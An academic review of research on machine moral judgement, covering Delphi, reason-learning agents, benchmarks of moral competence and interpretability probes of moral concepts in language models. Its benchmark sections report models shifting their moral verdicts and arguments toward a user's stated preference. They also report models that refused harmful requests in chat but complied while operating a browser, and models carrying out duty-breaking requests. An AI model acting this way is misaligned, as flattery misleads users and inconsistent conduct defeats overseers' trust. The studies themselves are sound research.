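Delphi learns from people's verdicts and starts with no list of moral principles. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues presented it as an experiment in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), and the public sent its online demonstration more than four million queries. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published a later account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

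The team built Delphi from UNICORN, a language model with 11 billion adjustable settings. Several of the researchers had helped to make UNICORN by training Google's T5 model further on common-sense questions. The team then trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations. Most of these came from an existing collection of short social rules, such as that it is rude to talk loudly in a library. The people who made the judgments were mainly educated, white Americans doing paid online tasks. The team created more training examples by reversing some of the rules. For example, they turned the rule that it is kind to protect others' feelings into the statement that it is rude to do so, which Delphi had to learn to reject.

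Delphi's answers often change sensibly with the details. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Its answers therefore depend on the agent's goal, at least when the query states it. But these examples do not require Delphi to infer the goal from a plan, or test whether it distinguishes a means from a side effect.

The training material also mixes manners with morals. Delphi calls throwing a meatball rude, which is reasonable but not really a moral judgment. Delphi's developers defend this by citing research that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. Because Delphi's training did not use the moral/conventional distinction, its success does not show whether a machine could learn the distinction in the way Dwyer thinks children cannot.

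Crowdworkers accepted 92.8% of Delphi's answers to 1,000 new queries from the same collection. The acceptance rates were 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and 79.5% for its successor GPT-4, neither of which was given sample answers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models need explicit moral teaching. However, GPT-3's rate rose to 82.8% when its prompt included sample answers, so much of its deficit may have come from lacking examples of the kind of answer the researchers wanted. The comparison also doesn't cover current general-purpose models, which have advanced a great deal since GPT-4.

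Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on only 0.1% of the judgments, or about 1,700, which is as many as a child could plausibly hear. But the underlying model had already learned from an enormous amount of text, so the result doesn't show that 1,700 judgments are enough for a learner without that earlier training.

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi carries out a procedure Rawls proposed in 1951, which was to collect people's judgments of many cases and look for the patterns behind them. Delphi performs only part of this procedure, because Rawls wanted principles that would explain the judgments and Delphi only gives further judgments. Similarly, a linguist who had a machine that could recognize grammatical sentences would still have to work out the grammar.

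### Delphi's mistakes and its critics

The researchers tested Delphi for prejudice by pairing 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, but 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people *should* have these rights, the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi had apparently learned something about how people treat the poor as well as how they think the poor should be treated.

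Delphi also did badly with some customs outside the United States. It called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean. It made another kind of error with unusual combinations, such as Jiang and colleagues' example of committing genocide if it creates jobs. Humans can weigh the small benefit against the vast harm. A system with a rule against killing and a short list of defences could judge this case without having seen it before. Errors of this kind suggest that Delphi judges new cases partly by how closely their wording resembles that of earlier ones.

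Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised the whole approach in 2022, arguing that a system that tells users an act is wrong is making a moral claim, even if its designers intend only to predict what people would say. They also objected to treating the pooled opinions of crowdworkers as a standard of ethics. The same year, Kathleen Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi standard questionnaires about morality. Its answers were somewhat inconsistent, but tended to reflect the values of the groups that supplied its training judgments.

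Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi mostly reflects the values of one part of the American population. They say they do not endorse its judgments and that it is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. They reject the view that moral disagreement makes such a project hopeless, arguing that societies also agree about a good deal. Their evidence includes Mikhail's work on the prohibition of homicide and the 42-country trolley survey.

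This reply is partly fair, since a system could reasonably learn the judgments that nearly everyone shares. But Delphi also gives a single verdict on contested cases, and a user who reads "it's wrong" cannot tell whether nearly everyone would agree or only a narrow majority. Talat's complaint about the form of the answers therefore still applies, even if Delphi predicts people's judgments well. This matters less for a theory of moral grammar, which is also meant to describe people's judgments without endorsing them.

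### Adding rules to learned judgments

The team tried to correct Delphi's errors in an improved version called Delphi+, for which they collected about 200,000 more judgments, many of them on queries about race, gender and other identities. The added judgments reduced the share of rights statements the system rejected from 1.3% to 0.7%.

They also built a hybrid version that adds written rules. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it works as follows.

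1. Another language model rewords the query, and a program splits it into parts such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi judges the original query, the rewordings and the parts.
3. A set of rules gives further verdicts. The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten principles of common morality, which include not killing and not causing pain.
4. The system looks for verdicts that contradict one another. It discards some of them, keeping as many as it can while removing as many contradictions as possible.
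5. The remaining verdicts decide the answer by majority vote.

The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the public and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones. It also lets people see which verdicts led to its answer.

Splitting the query into parts is a step towards a structural description, but the program does this mainly by looking for words such as "because", "if" and "by". These words often separate what someone does from why she does it. They would be less help with Footbridge, where readers have to work out that the man's body stops the trolley.

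*Reinforcement learning* trains a machine by trial and error, using numerical rewards. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, adds a component that learns moral reasons. In Dargasz's simulation, an agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People walk around on the bridge, and some fall into the river and will drown unless the agent rescues them.

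The agent's moral knowledge consists of default rules, which hold unless something more important overrides them. For example, the agent must rescue a person who is in the water and must not push a person off the bridge. It can learn which rule takes priority when it cannot obey both. Separate parts of the program then make sure the agent's behaviour meets its obligations, for instance by blocking any move that would knock someone into the river.

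The agent learns rules from a "moral judge". If the agent ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that the person was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds that rule. In early tests, the agent learned such rules and acted on them. But the judge was a program with written rules, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn rules from a teacher that already has them.

The judge's feedback is also more helpful than what most children get because it identifies the feature that matters, which a scolded child has to work out for herself.

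The default rules also leave out much of what Mikhail considers important. Dargasz suggests that an agent that has learned to put rescue first could justifiably push someone off the bridge to save a person from drowning. Mikhail's version of double effect would not excuse this if the person pushed then drowned, because one life does not outweigh another. The agent could learn the opposite priority just as easily. Neither priority depends on how many people are in danger or whether the agent is using the person on the bridge as a means.

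People also make exceptions to rules they accept, for example by letting a stranger with an emergency go to the front of a queue. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, studied whether language models could predict such judgments. Their prompts led a model through questions based on research into human moral thinking, such as what the rule is for and who would gain or lose if somebody broke it. The model predicted people's answers better this way than when it was asked directly for a verdict.

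In the 2022 experiment, the researchers chose the questions. The improvement suggests that their questions covered considerations that matter to people, but not that the model would have found these considerations by itself. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, so a current model might raise some of these questions without a prompt.

### What people still have to supply

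| System | Who describes the act | Where the rules come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Double effect in formal logic | Researchers, in formulas | Researchers |
| The 2015 model of intention | Researchers, in a diagram from which the model infers the intention | Researchers, with a few settings adjusted to fit people's answers |
| The 2017 model of moral learning | Researchers, as gains and losses for each person | Researchers supply six principles and the model learns their weights |
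| Delphi | The user, in a short phrase | No explicit rules; it learns from 1.7 million judgments |
| The reason-based agent | The researcher decides which facts the agent can detect | The agent learns them from a judge's corrections |

Working programs now implement several parts of the hypothesis. A program can separate means from side effects if it has a description of what causes what, and it can infer an intention from a plan. It can also learn weights or rules from examples and apply them to new people and situations. These programs are useful to defenders of moral grammar because they show that the theory is precise enough to run, and running it exposes problems such as the case of the drug that makes a patient sick.

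None of these systems performs the whole task of reading an ordinary story, building a structural description of it, and reaching a verdict by rules it has learned. Delphi accepts ordinary language but has no explicit description of the act's causes and intentions. The programs that use such descriptions get them largely from researchers. An obvious next step is to have a language model read the story and build the description, then have a model like the one from 2015 reach the verdict. Someone would still have to check the description independently of the verdict, as with Mikhail's act trees.

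Researchers also supplied the moral categories these systems use, deciding that death is bad, that six relationships matter, or that a person in the water is a relevant fact. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 2020 that machines might learn to recognize morally relevant facts themselves, much as people learn other skills. A skilled driver notices hazards that no manual lists because she has learned from experience how traffic behaves. A machine might similarly learn what matters to people by building a model of how they affect one another and correcting it when its predictions are wrong.

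A machine could plausibly learn to notice much of what a moral agent has to notice, such as that someone is frightened or has been left out. It is harder to see how it would discover that it had made a moral mistake. A bad driver finds out when she hits something, but someone who treats people unjustly may meet no resistance, and may even be praised if everyone around her shares her prejudice. The machine would need feedback from people whose moral judgment was already good, or some way to question the feedback it received.

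Designers chose each system's starting state, and none of the systems learned Mikhail's rules from the kind of experience children have. Delphi learned from far more text than any child encounters, and the smaller models began with moral principles or received them from a teacher. Work on these systems has therefore not tested assumptions about what is innate in children.

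## Tests of moral competence in language models

Unlike the purpose-built systems, language models can read any story a user types and reply with a moral verdict and reasons for it. It is hard to tell whether those reasons influenced the verdict. Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed ways to test this in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026).

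Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it bases them on morally relevant considerations. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish press report on the article, compares a model that only performs well to a student who passes an exam by copying from a classmate.

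Mikhail uses "competence" to mean whatever moral knowledge underlies a person's judgments, so someone with an orderly but cruel moral grammar would have it. That person would lack competence in Haas and colleagues' sense because her verdicts are not appropriate. Their definition also doesn't require rules, since a model could respond to the right considerations by comparing each case with thousands of others.

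### Three obstacles

The first obstacle is that an imitation of moral reasoning can look just like the real thing from outside, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Training text includes the standard moral test questions and much commentary on them, so a model may give a good answer from memory. The researchers therefore propose adversarial tests, which use unusual cases designed to expose imitation.

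In one example, a man who cannot father a child asks his own father to donate sperm. The child will be the man's biological half-sibling, which makes the arrangement sound like incest, but the usual objections to incest mostly don't apply. A model that condemns the arrangement as incest may be reacting to words associated with a taboo, while one that distinguishes it from incest has passed one test. The example became less useful once *Nature* published it, since later models may train on the discussion.

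The second obstacle is that many considerations can bear on one case, and their importance depends on context. The proposed remedy is to change one detail at a time. Deceiving your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party, so a model's verdict should change with the purpose of the deception but not with the day of the week. Success on many such pairs would be evidence that a model responds to the morally relevant details. But models are also sensitive to the format of a question. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open reply. Testers have to vary the format as well, or they may mistake this sensitivity for a change of moral view.

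The third obstacle is moral pluralism, which a better test cannot remove. Norms differ between cultures and professions, and one model may answer patients, students and soldiers in dozens of countries. Haas and colleagues suggest that a model should present a range of acceptable answers, or switch moral frameworks when a user specifies a context. Such a model would be quite unlike the child in Dwyer's theory of moral grammar, who acquires a single moral idiolect. In practice, a model that adapts to a user's moral framework is also hard to distinguish from one that flatters the user, because both can give the same reply.

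### Cases that arrive already sorted

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the moral abilities of language models and concluded that existing tests concentrate on whether models match human judgments. An accompanying experimental study, *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), identifies two further gaps: most test cases identify the morally relevant features for the model, and few tests check whether a model notices that it needs more information.

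In one published dilemma, Emma, a technology reviewer, finds that a company's product may harm its users. She must choose between criticising it publicly, which would damage the company's reputation, and staying silent to preserve the relationship. The story includes only morally relevant details, and the question lists the considerations on each side. Kilov and colleagues call such a case "pre-highlighted". Outside an experiment, Emma would also know irrelevant details, such as the product's colour and the weather on the day it arrived, and she would have to recognise for herself that a loose battery cover, for example, was morally relevant.

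The first experiment used 12 published cases of this kind. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3) listed the relevant features of each case, weighted them, gave reasons for them, reached a conclusion and said what other information would be useful. Twenty-two people without philosophical training did the same tasks, and the researchers kept the best human response to each case. Then 590 other people compared the responses in pairs. No model's responses did significantly worse than these human responses on any of the five tasks, and four models did significantly better at identifying relevant features.

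For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases, took out morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. They also collected answers from professional philosophers. This time three models did significantly worse than the non-philosophers at identifying relevant features, and none did better.

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, but the size of the effect is modest. They report log-odds, which convert into the chance that a model's response would beat the human one in a comparison:

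| Model | Published cases | New cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

The two experiments also used different human respondents, and their judges were mostly of different nationalities. If the second group of respondents wrote better answers, every model would look worse by comparison. To isolate the effect of highlighting, researchers would need to present the same case with and without it.

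The complaint about pre-highlighting is still sound, and it also applies to trolley problems. Readers of Footbridge have to work out that the man's body is used as a means, but the story contains little else to distract them. The experiment is weaker evidence about current models, since developers have replaced all six tested models with considerably more capable ones.

### Scoring the steps of an argument

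Another approach is to grade a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 moral scenarios and had experts list what good reasoning about each should include or avoid, for a total of more than 23,000 criteria. This suits dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, because a model can earn credit for noticing who would be affected, weighing a trade-off or giving advice that someone could act on, whichever option it recommends.

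Chiu and colleagues found that a model's size and its scores in mathematics, coding and science did not predict its score for moral reasoning. If moral reasoning were just general reasoning applied to moral topics, one would expect the scores to rise together. They also tested how well models reasoned within five ethical theories, using a separate set of 150 cases, and found that models favoured some, such as Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. They suggest that this may be a side effect of common training methods.

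A checklist does not solve the facsimile problem, because a model trained on many essays about dilemmas could learn what such essays usually mention. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, object more specifically that when two answers to a dilemma are both defensible, a model may argue well for one but would have argued equally well for the other if it had thought the user wanted that. Evaluators cannot detect this from a single transcript, however many criteria it meets.

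Low scores can also be misleading. In July 2026, researchers from the University of Connecticut, Carnegie Mellon University and the company Hugging Face tested whether twelve frontier models could reconstruct moral arguments, including one about the Means Principle, which is related to double effect. The models scored low at first, so the researchers changed the output format and the framing of the task and tested them again. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (RIET Lab, 2026) attributes much of the shortfall to format and framing rather than an inability to reason. In Mikhail's terms, these would be performance errors. The new tests provided independent evidence for this explanation, which is missing from many disputes about trolley verdicts.

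### Rearranging the same dilemma

Inconsistent answers can reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the right one. Someone who says that 3 + 1 is 4 but 1 + 3 is 5 has made a mistake, and Tennant and colleagues argue that the same is true of a model whose moral verdict changes when nothing relevant has changed.

Early results were poor. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's choice between them. They concluded that earlier claims about the moral preferences of language models could not be upheld. They submitted the article in July 2024, so they tested no models newer than that.

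Tennant and colleagues ran a much larger test on four later models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They took 200 dilemmas from MoReBench, each with one consideration for an act and one against. A program played the user in 48,000 conversations, which varied as follows:

- The consideration in favour came first or second.
- Both considerations arrived in one message or in two.
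- The user expressed no view, leaned towards the act or leaned against it.
- The user later added nothing, a remark about the weather or a new consideration that bore on the decision.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated each reply from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it), in steps of 0.25. Its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time, while two human raters matched each other 94% of the time.

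Remarks about the weather did not change any model's verdicts. New relevant considerations moved verdicts in the expected direction, by up to 0.66 points on everyday dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts moved least. When the new consideration favoured the act, they hardly moved on dilemmas that an AI agent might face.

This is better than the older results, but an off-topic message about the weather is easier to ignore than an irrelevant detail inside the story, which is what Kilov and colleagues used. Some of the relevant additions also weren't moral. In one case, the model advises a guest to expose a resort's unethical practices, and the guest replies that she has no WiFi and is leaving in two hours. The model can change its advice because the plan is impractical, without any moral insight.

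The order of the considerations influenced the models' verdicts more than it should. When the same considerations were given in the opposite order, the models switched between recommending an act and advising against it in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. They tended to favor whichever consideration came last, but the effect was significant only when the two came in separate messages. Splitting the considerations between messages, instead of giving both at once, reversed 10% to 24% of verdicts.

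The user's opinion had a smaller average effect. The verdicts of the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved towards it by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, at most about half a step on the scale, though some individual verdicts moved by as much as 1.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. Tennant and colleagues call the problem *moral deliberative sycophancy* because models also adjusted their arguments. Once the user had stated her preference, replies were more likely to contain language that justified it, such as phrases that would let her proceed with a clear conscience.

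Some of these changes are easier to defend than others. If a friend asks whether to leave her job and says she is inclined to, that is evidence about what she wants, and good advice could take it into account. It is much harder to justify favoring whichever consideration was mentioned last. But Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas without an obvious answer, so even a tiny shift could turn a weak yes into a weak no. They also ran each conversation only once, and the models' answers can vary a little when the same conversation is repeated, which probably accounts for some of the reversals.

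A defender of language models could call these order effects performance errors, as defenders of moral grammar do with order effects in people. The defender would need to show that the effects have a separate source, such as a general tendency to give too much weight to recent text. Tennant and colleagues mention one possible source, a failure to keep track of the state of a conversation. If that explanation is correct, the reversals are better evidence of how models handle long exchanges than of their moral principles, though a user who wants advice would still get an unreliable answer.

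### Whether models can rank wrongs

Suppose a model judges that wounding a bystander is worse than betraying an ally, betraying an ally is worse than destroying a temple, and destroying a temple is worse than wounding a bystander. The model may give a good argument for each judgment, but no ranking of the three acts is consistent with all of them. Together, the judgments violate transitivity, which requires that if x is worse than y and y is worse than z, then x is worse than z.

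Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast between January and April 2026. They used one-sentence descriptions of seven wrongs, each violating a different value, such as physical care, fairness, loyalty or sanctity. For each of the 21 possible pairs, the model had to reply "1" or "2" to indicate the worse act, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each reply. They did this with six sets of wrongs, presenting each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of answers per model and 60 in all.

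Write P(x, y) for the probability that a model picks x as worse than y. The researchers compared each set of answers with three standards:

- *A weak ranking.* Some single ranking exists such that P(x, y) is at least 1/2 whenever x stands above y. Of the 60 sets, 36 met this standard.
- *A firm ranking.* The same, but with P(x, y) at least 9/10. Eight sets met it.
- *A mixture of rankings.* The model's probabilities could result from drawing on several rankings, each of them consistent. Thirteen sets met this standard.

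A mixture of moral outlooks corresponds to the pluralism that Haas and colleagues want. Suppose a model draws equally on three outlooks, which rank wounding, betrayal and desecration in the orders WBD, BDW and DWB. Two thirds of the time, it will pick wounding over betrayal, betrayal over desecration, and desecration over wounding. Its answers form a circle overall, although each comes from a coherent outlook. Most of the actual results did not have this structure either.

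GPT-5.2 did best, with a weak ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and a firm ranking in 6. No other model had a firm ranking in more than one set.

Wasson and colleagues present the overall result as a failure, but the models produced a consistent ranking in three sets out of five, far more often than random answers would. There are 2^21 possible patterns of choice across 21 pairs and only 7! = 5,040 possible rankings, so coin flips would yield a consistent ranking about once in 416 sets.

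The results from the reversed presentations are more damaging. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking or how the answers failed to form one. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst of the seven wrongs to the sixth worst.

Averaging each model's 12 sets hid the differences between them. In the combined results, four of the five models seemed to rank physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, much as most people do, but the combined ranking matched none of the individual sets. The apparent agreement with people may simply reflect the choice of examples, since human raters had judged the examples of physical harm more severe than the examples of disloyalty in every set. Many earlier studies averaged in this way before reporting that models share human values.

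The circular rankings may not show a lack of moral competence, for two reasons. First, Wasson and colleagues needed the probability of the first word or symbol in the reply, so they had to switch off the step-by-step reasoning that many current models do before answering. They leave open whether reasoning would make the rankings more stable. Second, the test requires comparisons that a moral grammar need not provide. Mikhail's rules have no degrees of prohibition, so they would not help a person decide which of two forbidden acts was worse. A model could therefore fail this test while classifying every act correctly.

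### Means and side effects in new stories

Bystander and Footbridge appear so often in training text that a model's verdicts on them are weak evidence of moral competence. Researchers have therefore generated new stories. In 2024 Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues built a large collection of dilemmas in which the harm was either a necessary means or a side effect. GPT-4 and Claude 2 rated the harm less permissible when it was a means, as human participants did.

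So at least some older models reproduced the pattern central to Mikhail's theory outside the famous cases. But the wording of such a test can give away the answer, as shown by an earlier set of dilemmas from the same group, three of which Kilov and colleagues reprint. In one, an artist wants to take over a public space for an exhibition "as a means to" raising interest in art. In another, a clinic introduces digital records, and some elderly patients feel uncomfortable "as a side effect of" the improvement. A model could learn to lower its rating in response to the words "as a means to" without building any representation of the act.

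This removes the step that impresses Mikhail most, inferring the structure of an act from a story that never labels it. A fair comparison would use pairs like Ned and Oscar, which differ mainly in whether the harm is a means, but in unfamiliar settings and without verbal clues. The tester could then ask separately what the agent needed to happen for her plan to work. If a model answered correctly, and its verdicts varied with its answers from story to story, it would be doing something like what the act tree describes. Even then, its ratings might come from a learned association between certain plans and disapproval, which is also how Greene's learning account would explain the human pattern.

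People usually judge harm used as a means only slightly more harshly than harm caused as a side effect, so the size of the difference in a model's judgments matters too. A model that condemned every harmful means and excused every justified side effect would follow Mikhail's rules more closely than people do, which would make it a less accurate model of human judgment.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the distinction is morally relevant. If it is not, a model could ignore it and still be competent in Haas and colleagues' sense.

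### Stated reasons and actual conduct

Most people who judge harm used as a means more harshly than harm caused as a side effect cannot say why. By contrast, a language model trained to give helpful answers will almost always give a fluent reason when asked, so the fluency is not evidence that the reason produced the verdict.

Order effects give reason to doubt that a model's stated reasons fully explain its recommendations. A model might recommend an act when the argument for it comes last and advise against it when the order is reversed. Each reply may contain a sound case for its conclusion, but the model had the same facts both times, and the order of the arguments changed its answer. In the terms used for people, the model's express principles omit an operative factor.

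In 2025, Keenan Samway and colleagues used more than 600 trolley problems to compare the reasons language models give before and after answering. The models referred more often to duties when reasoning before the answer, and shifted towards good outcomes when explaining it afterwards. At least one of the two must therefore be an incomplete account of how the models reached their verdicts. Only the earlier reasoning can influence the answer, but even that may have little effect on it. The best test without looking inside the model is to alter the earlier reasoning and see whether the verdict changes.

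According to Wasson and colleagues, earlier research found that the values models report in questionnaires do not predict their later judgments. Models' conduct can differ from both. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues, in which models that refused harmful requests in conversation complied with them when operating a web browser. The models in that study are now old, and safety training for agents has changed since.

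Philosophy Bench, a 2026 test by Benedict Brady, presents newer models with 100 everyday situations, such as a sales director who demands confidential customer data before a deadline, or a doctor who tries to bypass the protocol to get a minor into a cancer trial. Three models score the responses by majority vote. The technology news site The Decoder reports in *Same prompt, different morals* that Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 24% of requests that would break a duty-based principle. Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused, with little reflection on whether doing so was right. OpenAI's GPT-5 models had the lowest rate of outright mistakes, 12.8%, and largely avoided moral language in their reasoning.

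The GPT-5 result is a reason not to judge a model's moral competence by how much it writes about ethics. Sliwa's Julie also does the right thing without explaining much. But in the benchmark, the models relied heavily on what users wanted, so they may have avoided mistakes by doing that rather than by responding to moral reasons.

Claude's results have a more visible source, a document of principles published by its developer, Anthropic. The document calls for standards of honesty substantially higher than those of ordinary human ethics, and the benchmark found that Claude differed most from other models on honesty. Researchers studying people have to infer the principles from their verdicts, whereas Anthropic had already written this one down. Training may still have given Claude a set of habits that mostly agree with the document but would depart from it in an unusual case.

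The benchmark also showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted most when instructed to favour duties or outcomes. Under Haas and colleagues' proposals, switching frameworks on request can be an advantage. Tennant and colleagues found that the same model also moved towards users' opinions. Whether this flexibility is a strength therefore depends on what triggers it, so a test needs to distinguish an instruction such as "answer as a Catholic hospital would" from a hint about what the user hopes to hear.

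Philosophy Bench compares models with one another, but it does not compare each model's conduct with its own stated judgment. To measure the gap between the two, a researcher would ask a model whether an act was wrong, then give a fresh copy of the model a task that required the act. A large gap would be alarming, but it would not by itself show that the model lacked moral competence, just as a similar gap in people does not show that they lack it.

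### How people rate models' advice

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o alongside advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

In *A moral Turing test*, a study listed among Google DeepMind's publications, participants read justifications for choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written them. They guessed correctly more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. They had no overall preference for the human justifications, and in especially difficult moral cases they preferred those from models. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed it came from a machine, regardless of who wrote it, so enthusiasm for AI alone doesn't explain the high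 ratings.

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that a current frontier model will almost always give a more sophisticated and sensible answer to a moral problem than most people would. It says that models decide on an enormous scale which requests to answer and which to deflect, and counts their success at this as evidence of a certain kind of normative reasoning. It also criticises sceptics for often relying on experience with inferior models.

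The complaint is a fair criticism of much of the research before 2026. Consistent success with unfamiliar problems would be evidence of competence, because a system that only remembered answers should eventually fail. But ratings of individual answers are a poor way to collect that evidence. In the moral Turing test, length, typing errors and the use of "I" all affected participants' guesses or their agreement, though none of these determines whether advice is sound.

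Raters may not recognise moral expertise. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, raters scored professional moral philosophers no higher than other people on any of the five tasks. Perhaps philosophers have no advantage with everyday problems, or perhaps the raters failed to detect one. If they failed to detect one, a model that outscored The Ethicist may only have written more agreeably.

A rater also sees only one answer to one version of a problem, so she cannot tell what the model would have advised if the letter had mentioned its considerations in a different order or the writer had hinted at the opposite preference. Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, told UAB Reporter that he does not think current systems have moral competence, but that future ones might. His doubt concerns how the systems produce their answers, so better ratings alone would give him little reason to change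 his mind.

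## What is found inside language models when they judge

A language model's verdicts and stated reasons do not reveal its operative principles, because very different computations can produce the same text. Researchers who study people have to work from answers, injuries and brain scans. But if a developer has published a model's weights, researchers can record every number the model computes while producing an answer, change some of those numbers, and run the same sentence again.

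### Reading a concept and altering it

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every word or word fragment. In a small model, the list might contain 2,048 numbers.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a concept from the hidden state. To build one for cruelty, a researcher would record hidden states for sentences with and without cruelty, then fit a weight to each number:

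score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are the numbers in the hidden state, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant. If the score is positive, the probe classifies the sentence as cruel. The weights define a direction in the space of possible hidden states, and a sentence scores higher the further its hidden state lies along that direction.

If the probe works on new sentences, the hidden state contains information about cruelty, or about something that usually accompanies it. But the model may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later stage uses. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may only be recognising individual words. A cruelty probe might similarly rely on words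 such as "stab" and "scream". *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

Researchers test whether a model uses a particular component or direction by intervening in its processing. They can replace a component's output with its average, which removes whatever it contributed to a particular sentence. They can copy a component's output from one sentence into the model's processing of another, which is called patching. Or they can add a direction to the hidden state, which is called steering. Removing almost any part of a model might do some damage, so researchers also need to remove randomly chosen parts for comparison. Steering can mislead in a different way, because adding a direction may change an answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to reach its answers.

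*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates that a plausible component may contribute little to a model's accuracy. The researchers trained a tiny model on the Moral Machine survey, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare, and searched for the units that compute which group of people has more moral weight. They found 45 such units out of 256. These accounted for only about 1.2 of the 14.4 percentage points by which the model's accuracy exceeded chance.

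### Directions for right and wrong

The search for morality inside language models began with a single direction in the representations of BERT, an early Google model. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) gave BERT questions such as "Should I lie?" about good, bad and neutral actions. They then calculated the direction along which its representations of these questions varied most. This direction accounted for about 26% of the variation, and an action's position along it correlated with people's ratings of the action. They named it the "moral direction", though they were measuring conformity to social norms in general, and they said they were not trying to show that such models "understand" morality.

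Later researchers used moral foundations theory to look for several directions. According to this theory, associated with Jonathan Haidt, moral judgment draws on a few innate concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It describes what people moralise, whereas Mikhail's theory describes how they analyse an act, so evidence for moral foundations in a model would not be evidence for act trees.

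In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each of the five foundations, and about 200 more on breaches of social norms as a control. To get a direction for care, for example, they subtracted the average hidden state for the other scenarios from the average for the care scenarios.

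Seven of the models had not yet been trained on feedback. In each of these, all five directions separated moral texts from the social-norm control, so the models had picked up the distinctions just by learning to predict text. Later training strengthened some of the directions and weakened others. Each separation was modest, between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations, even at the layer where it was greatest. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.71 means that a random moral text outscores a random control text about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

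Yu and colleagues also steered the models with these directions. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of a direction raised the model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion, and subtracting it lowered the score. The researchers acknowledge that they used one theory and mostly English text, scored answers before the models wrote out any reasoning, and did not check thoroughly for side effects such as changes in bias.

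They conclude that their results favor theories that divide morality into several independent parts over theories that reduce it to harm. This conclusion seems too strong, because they had sorted the scenarios into five categories before they looked for the directions. They would probably also have found separate directions for theft and arson. Some of the finer-grained components they linked to the foundations seem to track topics rather than moral concerns. One "care" component responds to descriptions of healthy low-calorie food, and one "authority" component responds to assistants' job titles.

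### How the foundations relate to one another

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added liberty to the five foundations and asked whether a model has one general detector of moral content, six unrelated ones, or something in between. Using three small models from the research institute Ai2, Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each foundation on 32 pairs of sentences, each with a moral sentence and a neutral one on the same topic.

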